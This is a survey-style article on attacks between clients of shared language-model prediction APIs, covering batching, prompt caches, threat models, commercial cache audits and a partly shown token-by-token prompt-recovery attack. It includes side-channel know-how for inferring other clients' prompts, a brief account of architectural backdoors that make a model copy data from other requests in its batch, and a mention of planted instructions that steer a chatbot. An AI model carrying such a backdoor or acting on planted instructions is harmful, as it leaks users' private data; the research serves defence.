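# Attacks between clients of a shared machine-learning model: threat models for cloud prediction APIs

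## How one hosted model serves many clients

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider hosts a trained model and sells its outputs to clients, who send requests over a network. Clients use a prediction API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns the model's outputs without giving access to the machine that runs it. A popular model has many clients at once, most of them strangers to each other and some of them competitors. The provider commonly runs their requests on the same machines, often at the same time. In an attack between clients, one paying client uses resources the service shares to read, alter or delay another client's work.

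Commercial prediction APIs spread in the 2010s, at first with fairly small models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and BigML that trained a model on a customer's uploaded data set and then answered queries, usually with a label and a confidence score. Google also let the model's owner charge other people to use it, at no less than $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Other services sold one ready-made model to everybody. The survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists Amazon's image recognition, which estimated the gender, age range and emotions of a person in a photograph, at $1,300 per million queries. Tramèr and colleagues studied an attack that harmed the model's owner and did not involve other clients of the same model. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they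 copied models hosted at Amazon and BigML, using their own models in place of a victim's.

A typical image classifier does about the same work for every picture, but the work varies widely between requests to the language-model APIs that followed in the 2020s. A request may contain ten words or a whole book, and nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. Providers therefore charge by the token, the piece of text (a word or part of one) that the model handles as a unit. For the same reason, their serving software continually reallocates memory and computing time between requests, and much of the contact between clients happens through this reallocation.

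### Why providers share one model

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) compares sharing a hosted model with using early time-sharing computers. Time-sharing let many people use one expensive machine and kept it busy, but it also forced operators to control access and isolate each user's data. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, are now expensive enough to push providers to share them among clients too.

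A private copy of the model for each client would sit idle most of the time. The closest measurements are of rarely used models that hold their own graphics processing units (GPUs), roughly as a private copy would. Xiang (2025), describing Alibaba's Aegaeon serving system, found that 94.1% of 779 models received 1.35% of the requests while holding 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. *C2CServe* (2026) reports that, over three weeks of Alibaba traffic to 89 models, the median active model was idle in 96% of observed hours. It also found that one model's burst often coincides with another's quiet period, so pooled demand is smoother than individual demand.

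Switching a private copy off between requests does not help much, because restarting it is slow. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, replayed a week of traffic to little-used services on 1,100 GPUs and released each service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8% of GPU time, assuming a service could restart in five seconds. But a cold start of their largest model took over four minutes, and the services promise a median wait of two or four seconds for the first token. Keeping the weights in ordinary memory cut the restart to about four seconds, which is tolerable for some customers but still slower than using a copy that is already running for another client.

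Sharing a model saves money even when every client is busy. To produce a token, the machine must move the model's weights through the processor, which takes the same time for one request as for fifty processed together in one pass. Such a group of requests is called a batch. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Analytics Vidhya, 2025) relays production figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in early 2025. An eight-GPU machine delivered about 14,800 output tokens a second, while each answer ran at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each machine was working on about 700 answers at once. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens cost about $0.30 in machine time. A client alone on the machine would pay about $21 for the same number of tokens, even if its answers ran ten times faster.

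A large customer can pay to avoid some of the competition with other clients for capacity. Google Cloud sells "Provisioned Throughput", a fixed-price subscription that reserves a rate of tokens for the customer rather than a dedicated machine.

### Two requests on their way through the service

Suppose a clinic and a law firm that don't know of each other use the same language model. The clinic sends a 1,500-token patient note and wants a 200-token summary. The law firm sends a 500-token question whose answer will be 1,000 tokens long.

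The provider first checks each request against the client's account and rate limits. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, according to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, and a client that exceeds any of these limits gets a 429 error with a time to wait. In an example from OpenAI, a client limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute uses up its allowance by sending 20 requests of 100 tokens each, although they contain only 2,000 tokens in total. Both companies set limits per organisation, not per person, so the clinic and the law firm have separate allowances. Both allowances still draw on a common pool of resources. In Google Cloud's pay-as-you-go service, a 429 error signals temporary contention for a shared resource, not a fixed quota. Google's earlier description of the pool said that each customer gets less throughput when more customers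 are active.

Next the service picks a replica, one of several identical running copies of the model. Google Cloud's global endpoint sends a request to the region with the most free capacity. Within one organisation and region, OpenAI considers both the load on each machine and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt's opening tokens, so that similar prompts tend to reach the machine that already holds work done on them. When traffic is heavy, some requests go to other machines. If a provider ran ten replicas and chose among them at random, requests from the clinic and the law firm would go to the same replica a tenth of the time. They would then share its memory, processors and queue.

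The scheduler is the part of the serving software that decides which waiting requests run in the next step. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, keeps a waiting queue in order of arrival and a running queue of requests in progress. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) explains that SGLang, a rival program, can move a request forward when its opening text matches text the machine has recently processed. In either case, the law firm's place in the queue depends on the other clients' requests.

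The first real computation is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. For every prompt token it also computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that later tokens will need. The software keeps these in the KV cache so as not to compute them again. They are bulky. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, work out the size per token as

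2 (key and value) × 5,120 (width of the model) × 40 (layers) × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB.

The clinic's note then takes up about 1.2 GB before the summary begins. On the 40 GB GPU that Kwon and colleagues use as their example, the weights fill about 65% of the memory, and close to 30%, around 12 GB, remains for all clients' KV cache. The finished conversations of the clinic and the law firm would together take up more than a fifth of that 12 GB. Software such as vLLM allocates the space in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens according to *vToken* (2026), from a pool shared by all requests on the replica.

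Keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore produce the same KV cache for that opening, so a provider can keep the cache from the first request and reuse it for the second. A cache kept this way is called a prompt cache. At DeepSeek, 56.3% of input tokens came from one. On most of its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store an opening and a tenth of the normal price for each later use. Over ten requests, the opening therefore costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times. If the cache serves more than one client, the law firm can infer from a fast or cheap answer that somebody else has already sent the same text.

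Decoding follows prefill. At each step, the model generates one token per request, appends it to the text and adds its keys and values to the KV cache. It repeats this about 200 times for the clinic and 1,000 times for the law firm. A single request leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle during this phase. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) measured a small model on one GPU and found that decoding throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of requests in the batch, while prefill throughput came close to its maximum with a single request. The savings from batching different clients' requests therefore come mostly from decoding.

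Older serving software used static batching, which started a group of requests together and admitted no others until all of them had finished. If the batch had room for two requests and held the clinic's and the law firm's, the clinic's slot would go unused for the last 800 of the 1,000 steps. At 50 milliseconds a step, a third client who arrived at the start would wait 50 seconds. Continuous batching, now the normal method, rebuilds the batch after every step, so the third client's request would enter after ten seconds, as soon as the clinic's summary was done. The other requests in the batch can therefore change many times before a given request is complete.

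A new request's prefill can still delay other requests' decoding, because a long prompt makes the step longer. Agrawal and colleagues recorded resulting pauses of several seconds in vLLM when it served a 34-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Their remedy, chunked prefill, limits the number of tokens in each step and splits long prompts across several steps. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and 32 requests are in the middle of their answers. Those requests use one token each, which leaves 480 for prompts, so the clinic's 1,500-token note takes four steps while the other answers continue.

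Requests in a batch share the model's weights and each processing step. In an ordinary language model they do not share any text, because each sequence attends only to its own earlier tokens. Some mixture-of-experts models, where tokens compete for places in specialised sub-networks, and some forms of quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, are exceptions. Requests can also slow each other down, because a step lasts until the whole batch is done. Wang and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model with room for 16 requests and let an attacker's very long answers make up half to three-quarters of the load. Other users' tokens each took about 5 milliseconds, or 7%, longer. The machine has to read every active request's KV cache at each step, so one client's long conversation slightly slows all the clients in the batch.

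The service usually streams the answer, sending each token as soon as it is generated, so a client can measure two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. If the clinic's request takes 0.1 seconds on the network, 0.3 in the queue and 0.2 in prefill, its TTFT is 0.6 seconds. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. A gap of 50 milliseconds means 20 tokens a second, about DeepSeek's production speed, and the remaining 199 tokens of the summary take about ten more seconds. A long queue or a slow prefill increases TTFT, while a crowded batch mostly increases time per output token.

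Finally, the provider bills the clinic and the law firm separately, each for its own tokens. But OpenAI, for example, also reports how many input tokens came from the prompt cache, and that count depends on what earlier requests stored there.

### The shared parts

Two kinds of sharing fall outside this path. First, some services train the model further on what clients send, or store finished answers and return them to later clients with similar questions, so a request can affect people who arrive weeks later. Second, everything described above runs on chips and programs that have faults unrelated to the model. The table lists the parts that clients may share and the kind of harm each makes possible: loss of confidentiality (one client learns about another's data), correctness (one client changes another's answers) or availability (one client slows or blocks another).

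| Shared part | What two clients have in common | Confidentiality | Correctness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Stored keys and values for identical opening text | Yes: speed or price reveals a match | Not in normal operation | Slightly: one client's entries can push out another's |
| Batch computation | One pass through the model | Yes, in models that mix requests | Yes, in models that mix requests | Slightly: a heavy batch is slower for all |
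| Memory and queue | KV cache space and places in line | Limited: delays reveal how busy the machine is | No | Yes |
| Learned weights and stored answers | What the service keeps from earlier clients | Yes: the service may repeat one client's data to another | Yes | Possible, if the model gets worse for everyone |
| Hardware and serving software | Chips, drivers and the program that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

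## Who trusts whom, and what isolation between clients means

A request can involve up to four parties. A supplier trains the model, and a provider runs it and sells the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each do both, but a hosting firm can run a model that somebody else trained and published. Clients either buy from the provider directly or go through a relay, which is a reseller or gateway that forwards many customers' requests.

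A client trusts the provider in two ways. A clinic that sends in a patient note to be summarised relies on the provider not to misuse the note, which the provider's machines have to read. The clinic also relies on the provider to stop another client, such as a law firm, from reading the note or changing or delaying the summary. A provider could keep its own staff away from the note and still let the law firm learn about it through a shared cache.

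The provider trusts no client. Opening an account usually takes little more than an email address and a payment method, so a service with many thousands of clients has to expect some hostile ones. Clients have no reason to trust each other either, because they have no contract with one another and cannot find out who else is using the same machine.

The provider and its clients also trust the model's supplier, since they assume that the model computes each answer from the requesting client's input alone. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its threat model, an attacker, who could be a supplier, an insider or the hosting provider itself, changes the model's structure before deployment so that a secret trigger in one request can make the model copy data from other requests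 in the batch.

Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that providers tell clients apart only by account, so providers cannot separate people who share one. Separating clients by account suits a company whose employees form a single trust domain, although its payroll team may still want its prompts kept from other departments. It works poorly for a relay's customers, who may be strangers to one another but all reach the provider through the same account.

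### How other threat models differ

Secure inference, also called private inference, is for clients who do not trust the provider with their data. In the most common design, the client encrypts its input, the server runs the model on the encrypted input, and only the client can decrypt the result. Most secure inference protocols assume that both sides are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A malicious party may break the protocol in any way.

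In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) argue that this assumption is reasonable for the server but not for the clients. The server belongs to one company with strict access controls and a reputation to lose. Clients are numerous, have varied motives and control their own software, and a single dishonest one is enough to break the assumption. The same reasoning supports the trust assumptions above, but the malicious client in *RobPI* attacks the service rather than other clients. In the main example, a person without administrator rights makes small changes to a photograph until an encrypted face-recognition system accepts it as an administrator's. The attack needed three to eight times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks, and adding noise to the model's last layers cut its success rate by about 92%. Such encryption hides the clinic's note from the provider, but it doesn't stop the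 law firm from filling the queue ahead of the clinic.

An eavesdropper on the network needs no account with the service. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, consider an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on a café's Wi-Fi who records a user's encrypted traffic with a chatbot. Encryption hides the words, but the observer can still measure the size of each piece of a streamed answer and the time between pieces. They trained classifiers to pick out 100 rewordings of a question about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, and tried this on 28 models. They then projected the results to traffic in which about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 of the models, the classifiers would catch 5 to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm.

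The eavesdropper needs a place on the victim's network path. A client who attacks another client can do so from another continent, and sees only the answers to its own requests, not the victim's packets. Padding the packets hinders the eavesdropper, although McDonald and Bar Or found that it did not fully stop the attack. Padding does not protect against a client who measures how long its own requests take.

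Some clients attack only the provider. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, the US standards institute, describes the main methods. In model extraction, the client sends queries to reconstruct the model, as Tramèr and colleagues did with models hosted by Amazon and BigML. Researchers have since used queries to recover the undisclosed width of commercial language models and one layer of their weights. In membership inference, the client tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

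These attacks would work just as well if the attacker were the service's only client, whereas an attack between clients needs another client as its victim. The two categories overlap when a provider trains its model on what clients send, because the training data then includes other clients' requests. In work on prompt caches, "membership inference" also means determining whether a text is in the cache.

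### What the official lists cover

NIST's taxonomy has no entry for one client attacking another through shared serving. The closest category is availability, where Vassilev and colleagues define a breakdown as interference that keeps other users from getting timely service. An energy-latency attack can cause such a breakdown and requires only the ability to send queries. The category covers this harm but not how one client's requests come to affect another's. The entry "Leaking information from user interactions" covers a different attack, in which hidden instructions planted in material that a chatbot reads make it coax a user into revealing something such as a name.

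The omission is partly deliberate, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Those taxonomies suit timing leaks from a cache, which computer security has dealt with for decades, but they are a poor fit for models that mix requests in a batch, as some mixture-of-experts models do. In such models, one client's requests can affect another's results through the model's own calculations, and a security team that checks only the platform would not look for this.

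The other widely used list comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. It published the third version of its top ten for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. None of the ten titles in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* mentions an attack between clients. "Sensitive information disclosure" could include the result of such an attack, but the title does not specify how the information is disclosed. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" concerns databases that store documents in numerical form for searching. SC Media warns of leaks between users who share such a database, but these users share a document store, not necessarily a model. Cyber Security News describes a third category, "unbounded consumption", as including "resource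 starvation on shared clusters", which comes close to one client delaying another. Model theft is no longer on the list; Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped it.

The 2026 edition also maps its risks to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A provider that reaches ATLAS through the OWASP list starts from the same ten headings, and none of them would lead it to check what its clients share.

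### Isolation as noninterference

Suppose the service ran the same afternoon twice, with the law firm sending identical requests both times but the clinic sending different notes. The service isolates the law firm from the clinic if the law firm cannot tell the two runs apart by anything it receives, including the timing. Security researchers call this property noninterference, a term that Sun and Xiao trace to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer.

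Taken literally, the property is too strict for any service with a shared queue. The law firm may wait slightly longer on an afternoon when the clinic sends a request than on one when it doesn't. Sun and Xiao cite earlier work showing that schedulers that never idle while work is waiting reveal to each user how busy the others are. A usable definition must therefore specify which differences in the victim's requests to hide, from whom, and how much leakage to tolerate.

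Sun and Xiao give such a definition for shared prompt caches. Let W be a workload consisting of all the active accounts and everything they send, and let one account, *a*, be the victim. Let W<sup>a</sup> be the same workload, except that fresh random tokens replace every text that *a* has in common with another account. If the law firm has guessed the clinic's note and sent it as a test, the note is a text in common, so the guess matches something in W but nothing in W<sup>a</sup>.

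Next, let O be the set of accounts that the attacker holds, and let V<sub>O</sub>(W) be its view, the complete record of what those accounts receive. The service is (β, ε)-secure if

TV(V<sub>O</sub>(W), V<sub>O</sub>(W<sup>a</sup>)) ≤ ε

for every workload, every victim that meets certain conditions, and every set of attacking accounts within a rate budget β. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two workloads give to the same event. In words, replacing the victim's shared texts with random ones may change what the attacker sees by at most ε.

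When a single text differs, this distance equals the advantage of the best possible attacker. The advantage is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is not. At ε = 0 the attacker can only guess. If the text is equally likely to be in the cache or not, an attacker with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.98 is right 99% of the time.

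A high advantage is less useful when few of the tested texts are in the cache. Suppose the attacker misjudges 1% of cached texts and 1% of uncached texts, which gives an advantage of 0.98, and tests 1,000 texts of which one is cached. It will almost certainly find that one, but it will wrongly report about ten others as cached. Only about one in eleven "cached" answers will be right, unless the attacker can repeat the test or already has reason to suspect a particular text.

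The budget β limits how much the attacker can send. In any period of *t* seconds, the attacker may send at most *b* + *rt* requests, where *b* is the largest permitted burst and *r* is the long-run rate. With a burst of 50 and a rate of one request per second, the attacker can send at most 110 requests in a minute. Similar limits apply to input tokens and to the number of requests in progress. The budget covers all the attacker's accounts together, so opening a second account can double it.

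The attacker must not be using the victim's account, and the victim must fix the length of its answers in advance. The content of those answers also must not affect what the victim does next in ways that others could notice, though the victim may time its later requests by when answers arrive. Suppose the clinic's software sends ten follow-up requests whenever a summary mentions an emergency. The law firm might notice the extra load and infer the emergency. No separation of the cache could prevent that, so Sun and Xiao exclude such cases.

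The definition is demanding because the inequality must hold for every workload, including an idle machine, where no other traffic blurs the attacker's measurements. That is a fair test, because providers keep cached text for five minutes to 24 hours, and an attacker can wait for a quiet moment within that time. The view also includes all the attacker's later requests, on all its accounts. Sun and Xiao compared the threat models of twelve proposed cache defences and found that all of them evaluated the leak only through the response to the attacker's own test request.

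The definition allows the law firm to learn that somebody is sending long prompts, because the clinic is equally busy in W and W<sup>a</sup>. It also does not limit how one client can affect another's answers. Preventing that requires a separate condition: the clinic's answers must stay the same when its requests are fixed and the law firm's vary. Küchler and colleagues apply this kind of noninterference to requests in the same batch. Changes in the clinic's waiting time are unavoidable on a shared machine, so the criterion for availability is how much delay the law firm can cause within its limits.

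### What the attacker needs

An ordinary client sees the answers to its own requests, the arrival time of each piece of text, error codes, response headers, token counts and bills. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token. These can reveal a change in the model's calculations too small to alter any word of the answer. The client cannot see or control anyone else's traffic and has no access to the machine.

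Published attacks often assume more than this. The ladder below runs roughly from what any client has to what hardly any client could get.

| Assumption | What the attacker has | How a client might get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary use | One account and the responses to its own requests | Signing up |
| 2. Several accounts | A larger total allowance, spread over accounts the provider cannot link | Signing up again under other details |
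| 3. Knowledge of the serving software | The scheduling rules, cache block size and tokens per step | Reading open-source code, or timing its own requests |
| 4. Co-location on a replica | Requests on the copy of the model that handles the victim's | Sending many requests, or requests that resemble the victim's |
| 5. The same batch | A request in progress during the same pass as the victim's | Being active on that replica at the right moment |
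| 6. Control of batch order | The power to choose positions within the batch, and perhaps its other members | No API setting; at best some influence through arrival times |
| 7. A local copy of the model | The weights, for experiments in private | Downloading them, if the supplier publishes them |
| 8. Prior tampering with the model | A hidden change made before deployment | Access to the supplier, the provider or their tools |

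Extra accounts are cheap and help an attacker in two ways. First, they get around limits on bursts of requests. One of Sun and Xiao's tests sends 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. If a provider enforced its per-minute limits second by second, a single account would need an allowance of about 3,000 requests a minute to run that test, but a few accounts with smaller allowances could split the requests between them. The attacker can reuse the same accounts for every later test. Second, extra accounts defeat any defence that hides a cache hit only from the account that caused it, because the attacker can send the test from one account and measure from another.

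Many providers do not publish their serving software's settings, but a client can measure some of them. Suppose the software processes up to 2,048 prompt tokens per step, which is vLLM's default on one common GPU. If a client sends a burst of 512-token requests to an idle machine, the first output tokens come back for four requests at a time, and the client can work out the limit from that.

Co-location depends on how the provider routes requests. If the provider assigns each request at random to one of ten replicas, an attacker who sends 22 requests has a 90% chance of reaching the clinic's replica at least once. Routing requests by their opening text can help the attacker more, because a correct guess at the clinic's prompt may go straight to the replica that holds the original. An attack on the prompt cache can succeed without the attacker ever sharing a batch with the clinic, because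 cached text remains after the clinic stops sending requests.

To share a batch, the attacker must also have a request running on the same replica during the ten seconds or so that the clinic's summary takes to generate, and it will rarely know when that is. It is even harder to justify assuming that the attacker controls the order of requests within the batch, since a prediction API doesn't let its clients set that order.

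The ladder ranks difficulty only roughly, and an attack may need a high rung without needing all the lower ones. A local copy is free to download for an open-weight model and almost impossible to get for a closed one. Küchler and colleagues give their attacker a tampered model and a place in the victim's batch, but assume that positions in the batch are random or independent of the data. A published attack on mixture-of-experts models, which Sun and Xiao mention in passing, assumes a copy of the model and control of the victim's batch, but no tampering.

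The ladder also leaves out what the attacker knows about the victim's text. In Sun and Xiao's setting, the attacker already has a candidate text and wants to know whether somebody sent it. The law firm might have the clinic's standard form, missing only the patient's name, and could try one name after another. But each test takes time, and the clinic's text must still be in the cache when the law firm tries the right name.

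## Reading other clients' prompts through a shared prompt cache

When clients share a prompt cache, one client may be able to infer what another has sent from a faster or cheaper answer, or from a better place in the queue. How much a client can learn depends on how the serving software looks for matches.

### How the cache finds a match

The software needs a quick way to tell whether a new prompt starts like an old one. vLLM computes a hash for each 16-token block of the prompt. Hashing only the block's own tokens would not work: in "How do you do?", as Wu and colleagues point out, the two occurrences of "do" have different keys and values. The software therefore chains the hashes. For a block size of B tokens, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule as

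h<sub>0</sub> = H(tokens 0 to B − 1)

h<sub>j</sub> = H(h<sub>j−1</sub>, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1)

where H is the hash function. Since each hash feeds into the next, two prompts have the same h<sub>j</sub> only if they agree on every token up to the end of block j. For a new prompt, the software looks up h<sub>0</sub>, then h<sub>1</sub>, and so on until a lookup fails. It reuses the blocks it has found and computes the rest. The result is the longest shared opening, rounded down to a whole number of blocks.

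The clinic's 1,500-token note fills 93 blocks, with 12 tokens left over. If the law firm sends a text that matches only the note's first 100 tokens, the cache matches six blocks, or 96 tokens. If only the first token differs, no blocks match. SGLang stores openings in a radix tree, where two prompts share a branch up to the first token on which they differ, so it can match all 100 tokens in the first case.

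The formula doesn't depend on who sent the text, so any client whose prompt has the same opening gets the same blocks unless the provider adds something to the hash.

Both programs keep old entries until memory runs out, then discard the least recently used. In the version of SGLang that Wu and colleagues describe, the program responds to full memory by deleting everything except the entries of the running batch. The clinic's note can therefore stay in a replica's memory long after the clinic has received its summary, though for less time if the replica is busy.

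### What a hit reveals

If the law firm sends a text it has never sent before and gets a cache hit, another client must have sent a prompt with the same opening since the cache was last cleared. The law firm cannot tell from the hit which client sent the prompt or what the rest of it contained.

Many hits are also uninformative. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on real prompt collections in which up to 30% of reuse was between different users. Much of the text that users share is stock wording. The law firm learns nothing from a hit on "You are a helpful assistant", but it learns a great deal from one that continues past a patient's name.

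Testing a text also stores it in the cache. When the law firm sends the same text again, it may hit its own copy, so it gets only one clean measurement unless it can clear the cache or wait for the entry to expire. This makes it hard to average out noise in the timing.

An attacker who already has a text could use a single request to check whether another client has submitted it. For example, a company might test a confidential contract to see whether a rival's lawyers are working on it. Recovering an unknown prompt takes many requests, and with each one the attacker must detect a match only slightly longer than the last. The evidence from commercial APIs is much stronger for checking known texts than for recovering unknown ones.

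### Testing commercial APIs for a known text

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. The researchers sent both the victim's and the attacker's prompts, so they knew what was in the cache and did not read anyone else's prompts.

To produce a cache miss, the researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which makes each letter one token. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 letters is below 10<sup>−25</sup>. To produce a hit, the victim's account sent one new random prompt up to 25 times, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The researchers requested one token of output, so the total response time was the time to first token. They collected 250 timings from each procedure in random order,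 using new letters every time to avoid cache hits from their own earlier tests.

Their null hypothesis was that the API did not cache prompts at the level of sharing under test, in which case both sets of timings would follow the same distribution. They checked it with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time *t*, take the share of supposed hits faster than *t* and subtract the share of misses faster than *t*. The test uses the largest such difference, D. With 250 timings on each side and no caching, the probability of a difference of at least D is roughly

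p ≈ exp(−250 D<sup>2</sup>).

Gu and colleagues reported caching only when p fell below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and they lowered that threshold when they ran several tests on one API. Solving for D at p = 10<sup>−8</sup> gives about 0.27.

D is also the advantage of an attacker who answers "cached" whenever a response arrives before the best cut-off time. The audit could therefore detect a cache only if timing one response gave this attacker an advantage of at least 0.27, enough to be right about 64% of the time when a hit and a miss are equally likely. The APIs without detected caching showed no trace of a weaker signal, since none had a p-value below 0.1.

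Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache across all users: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the affected model was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared entries only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

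The signal was strongest at Replicate. Its p-value of 8.6 × 10<sup>−150</sup> is the smallest that two sets of 250 timings can give, which means every hit arrived before every miss. At the other six providers, hit and miss timings overlapped. Gu and colleagues summarise accuracy as average precision, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attacker scores 1. These six scored between 0.70 and 0.90. An attacker who counted only the fastest responses as hits would seldom be wrong, but would miss many cached texts.

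The attack needed only one request from the victim at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, five at Deep Infra and Lepton, and 25 for the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure. Gu and colleagues suggest that requests to these models were routed among several servers with separate caches, so the victim's prompt had to be cached on enough of them for the attacker to find a copy. A clinic that sends a note only once would be harder to detect there. Even with 25 victim requests per timing, a test on a chat model cost only $1.69 to $8.44.

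DeepSeek's API had a documented cache and reported how many input tokens came from it, but response times for cache hits and misses did not differ measurably. The lack of a timing difference therefore does not prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek's token count confirmed that each user had a separate cache. If a provider returned such a count for a cache shared between users, an attacker could use it to detect hits without measuring response times.

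The answer itself can also reveal a hit. OpenAI's embedding model usually took between 75 and 125 milliseconds to respond, but about 35 on a cache hit. The numbers it returned on a hit differed from the usual ones by roughly 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> in each coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored keys and values at lower precision than it computed them. Delaying the fast responses would not have hidden this difference.

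The auditors told the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model by the time the audit was published. The audit therefore describes the services as they were in autumn 2024. The large providers listed by Pennas and colleagues now limit sharing to an organisation, an account or something smaller. The leak in vLLM is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46570, and vLLM now lets operators separate clients, though this is optional. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) has since examined the same question for gateways that resell access to models.

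### When the difference in time is readable

A cache hit saves the time needed to prefill the matched tokens. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 26 billion. On a GPU that sustains 150 trillion operations a second, a match of 1,000 tokens would save about 170 milliseconds, but a match of one 16-token block would save less than 3 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network delay can easily hide the smaller saving. Gu and colleagues saw this on three commercial APIs, where their accuracy in detecting cache hits was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as prompts became shorter.

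Pennas and colleagues measured the gap on their own machines, where they could vary one condition at a time. They compared hits with misses by measuring the overlap of the two timing distributions, which is the area under both curves. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never meet. It equals one minus the total variation distance, so at an overlap of 0.8 the best possible attacker has an advantage of 0.2 from a single timing.

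At one request per second, a model with half a billion parameters showed almost no timing gap between cache hits and misses at any prompt length, because recomputing the prompt took little time. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters showed a gap beyond a certain length, which was shorter for larger models. The gap widened as the shared opening grew.

On Fireworks, however, Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and accuracy. The two results are compatible if a commercial provider runs its larger models on more or faster chips, which would offset the extra computation. An attacker would do better to measure the API than to rely on its model's size.

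Heavy traffic can hide the gap between hits and misses. When Pennas and colleagues increased the request rate for a 13-billion-parameter model, with prompt openings of up to 500 tokens, waiting and batching made up most of the TTFT, and hits became almost as slow as misses. Faster hardware also helps the victim. A seven-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap on Nvidia's H100 GPU than on the older A100 because the H100 processed misses more quickly, so a hit saved less time.

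These conditions make the attack much easier for an attacker who tests long texts on a large model when traffic is low than for one who needs to detect a single additional token.

### Guessing an unknown prompt piece by piece

Suppose an attacker wants to recover an unknown passage of *n* tokens and has *c* plausible candidates for each. Guessing the whole passage at once could take *c*<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. If the cache matches prompts token by token, the attacker can find the first token, keep it, and move on to the second. That takes at most *n* × *c* attempts, and about half as many on average if all candidates are equally likely. For ten tokens with 100 candidates each, the attacker needs at most 1,000 attempts instead of 10<sup>20</sup>.

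The saving disappears if the cache confirms only whole blocks. With blocks of B tokens, the attacker needs about (*n*/B) × *c*<sup>B</sup> attempts. For B = 16 and *c* = 100, the first block alone takes 10<sup>32</sup> attempts. The attack becomes manageable again if the attacker already knows most of the block. For example, if a standard form supplies 14 of the 16 tokens, 10,000 attempts cover every combination of the other two.

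Wu and colleagues presented their attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It targets SGLang, which matches prompts to its cache token by token. The attack uses the order in which answers come back, so it doesn't need to measure tiny time differences. SGLang's scheduling rule, longest prefix match, first serves the waiting request with the longest cached opening, so one extra matching token is enough to change the order.

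Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker runs a language model on its own computer to propose likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". This model must split text into tokens in the same way as the target, but providers commonly publish how their models do this. The attacker also prepares a set of identical filler requests that continue the recovered text with something very unlikely, such as "%". It then sends a group of fillers, followed by the candidates and another group of fillers, and asks for only one token of output from each request.

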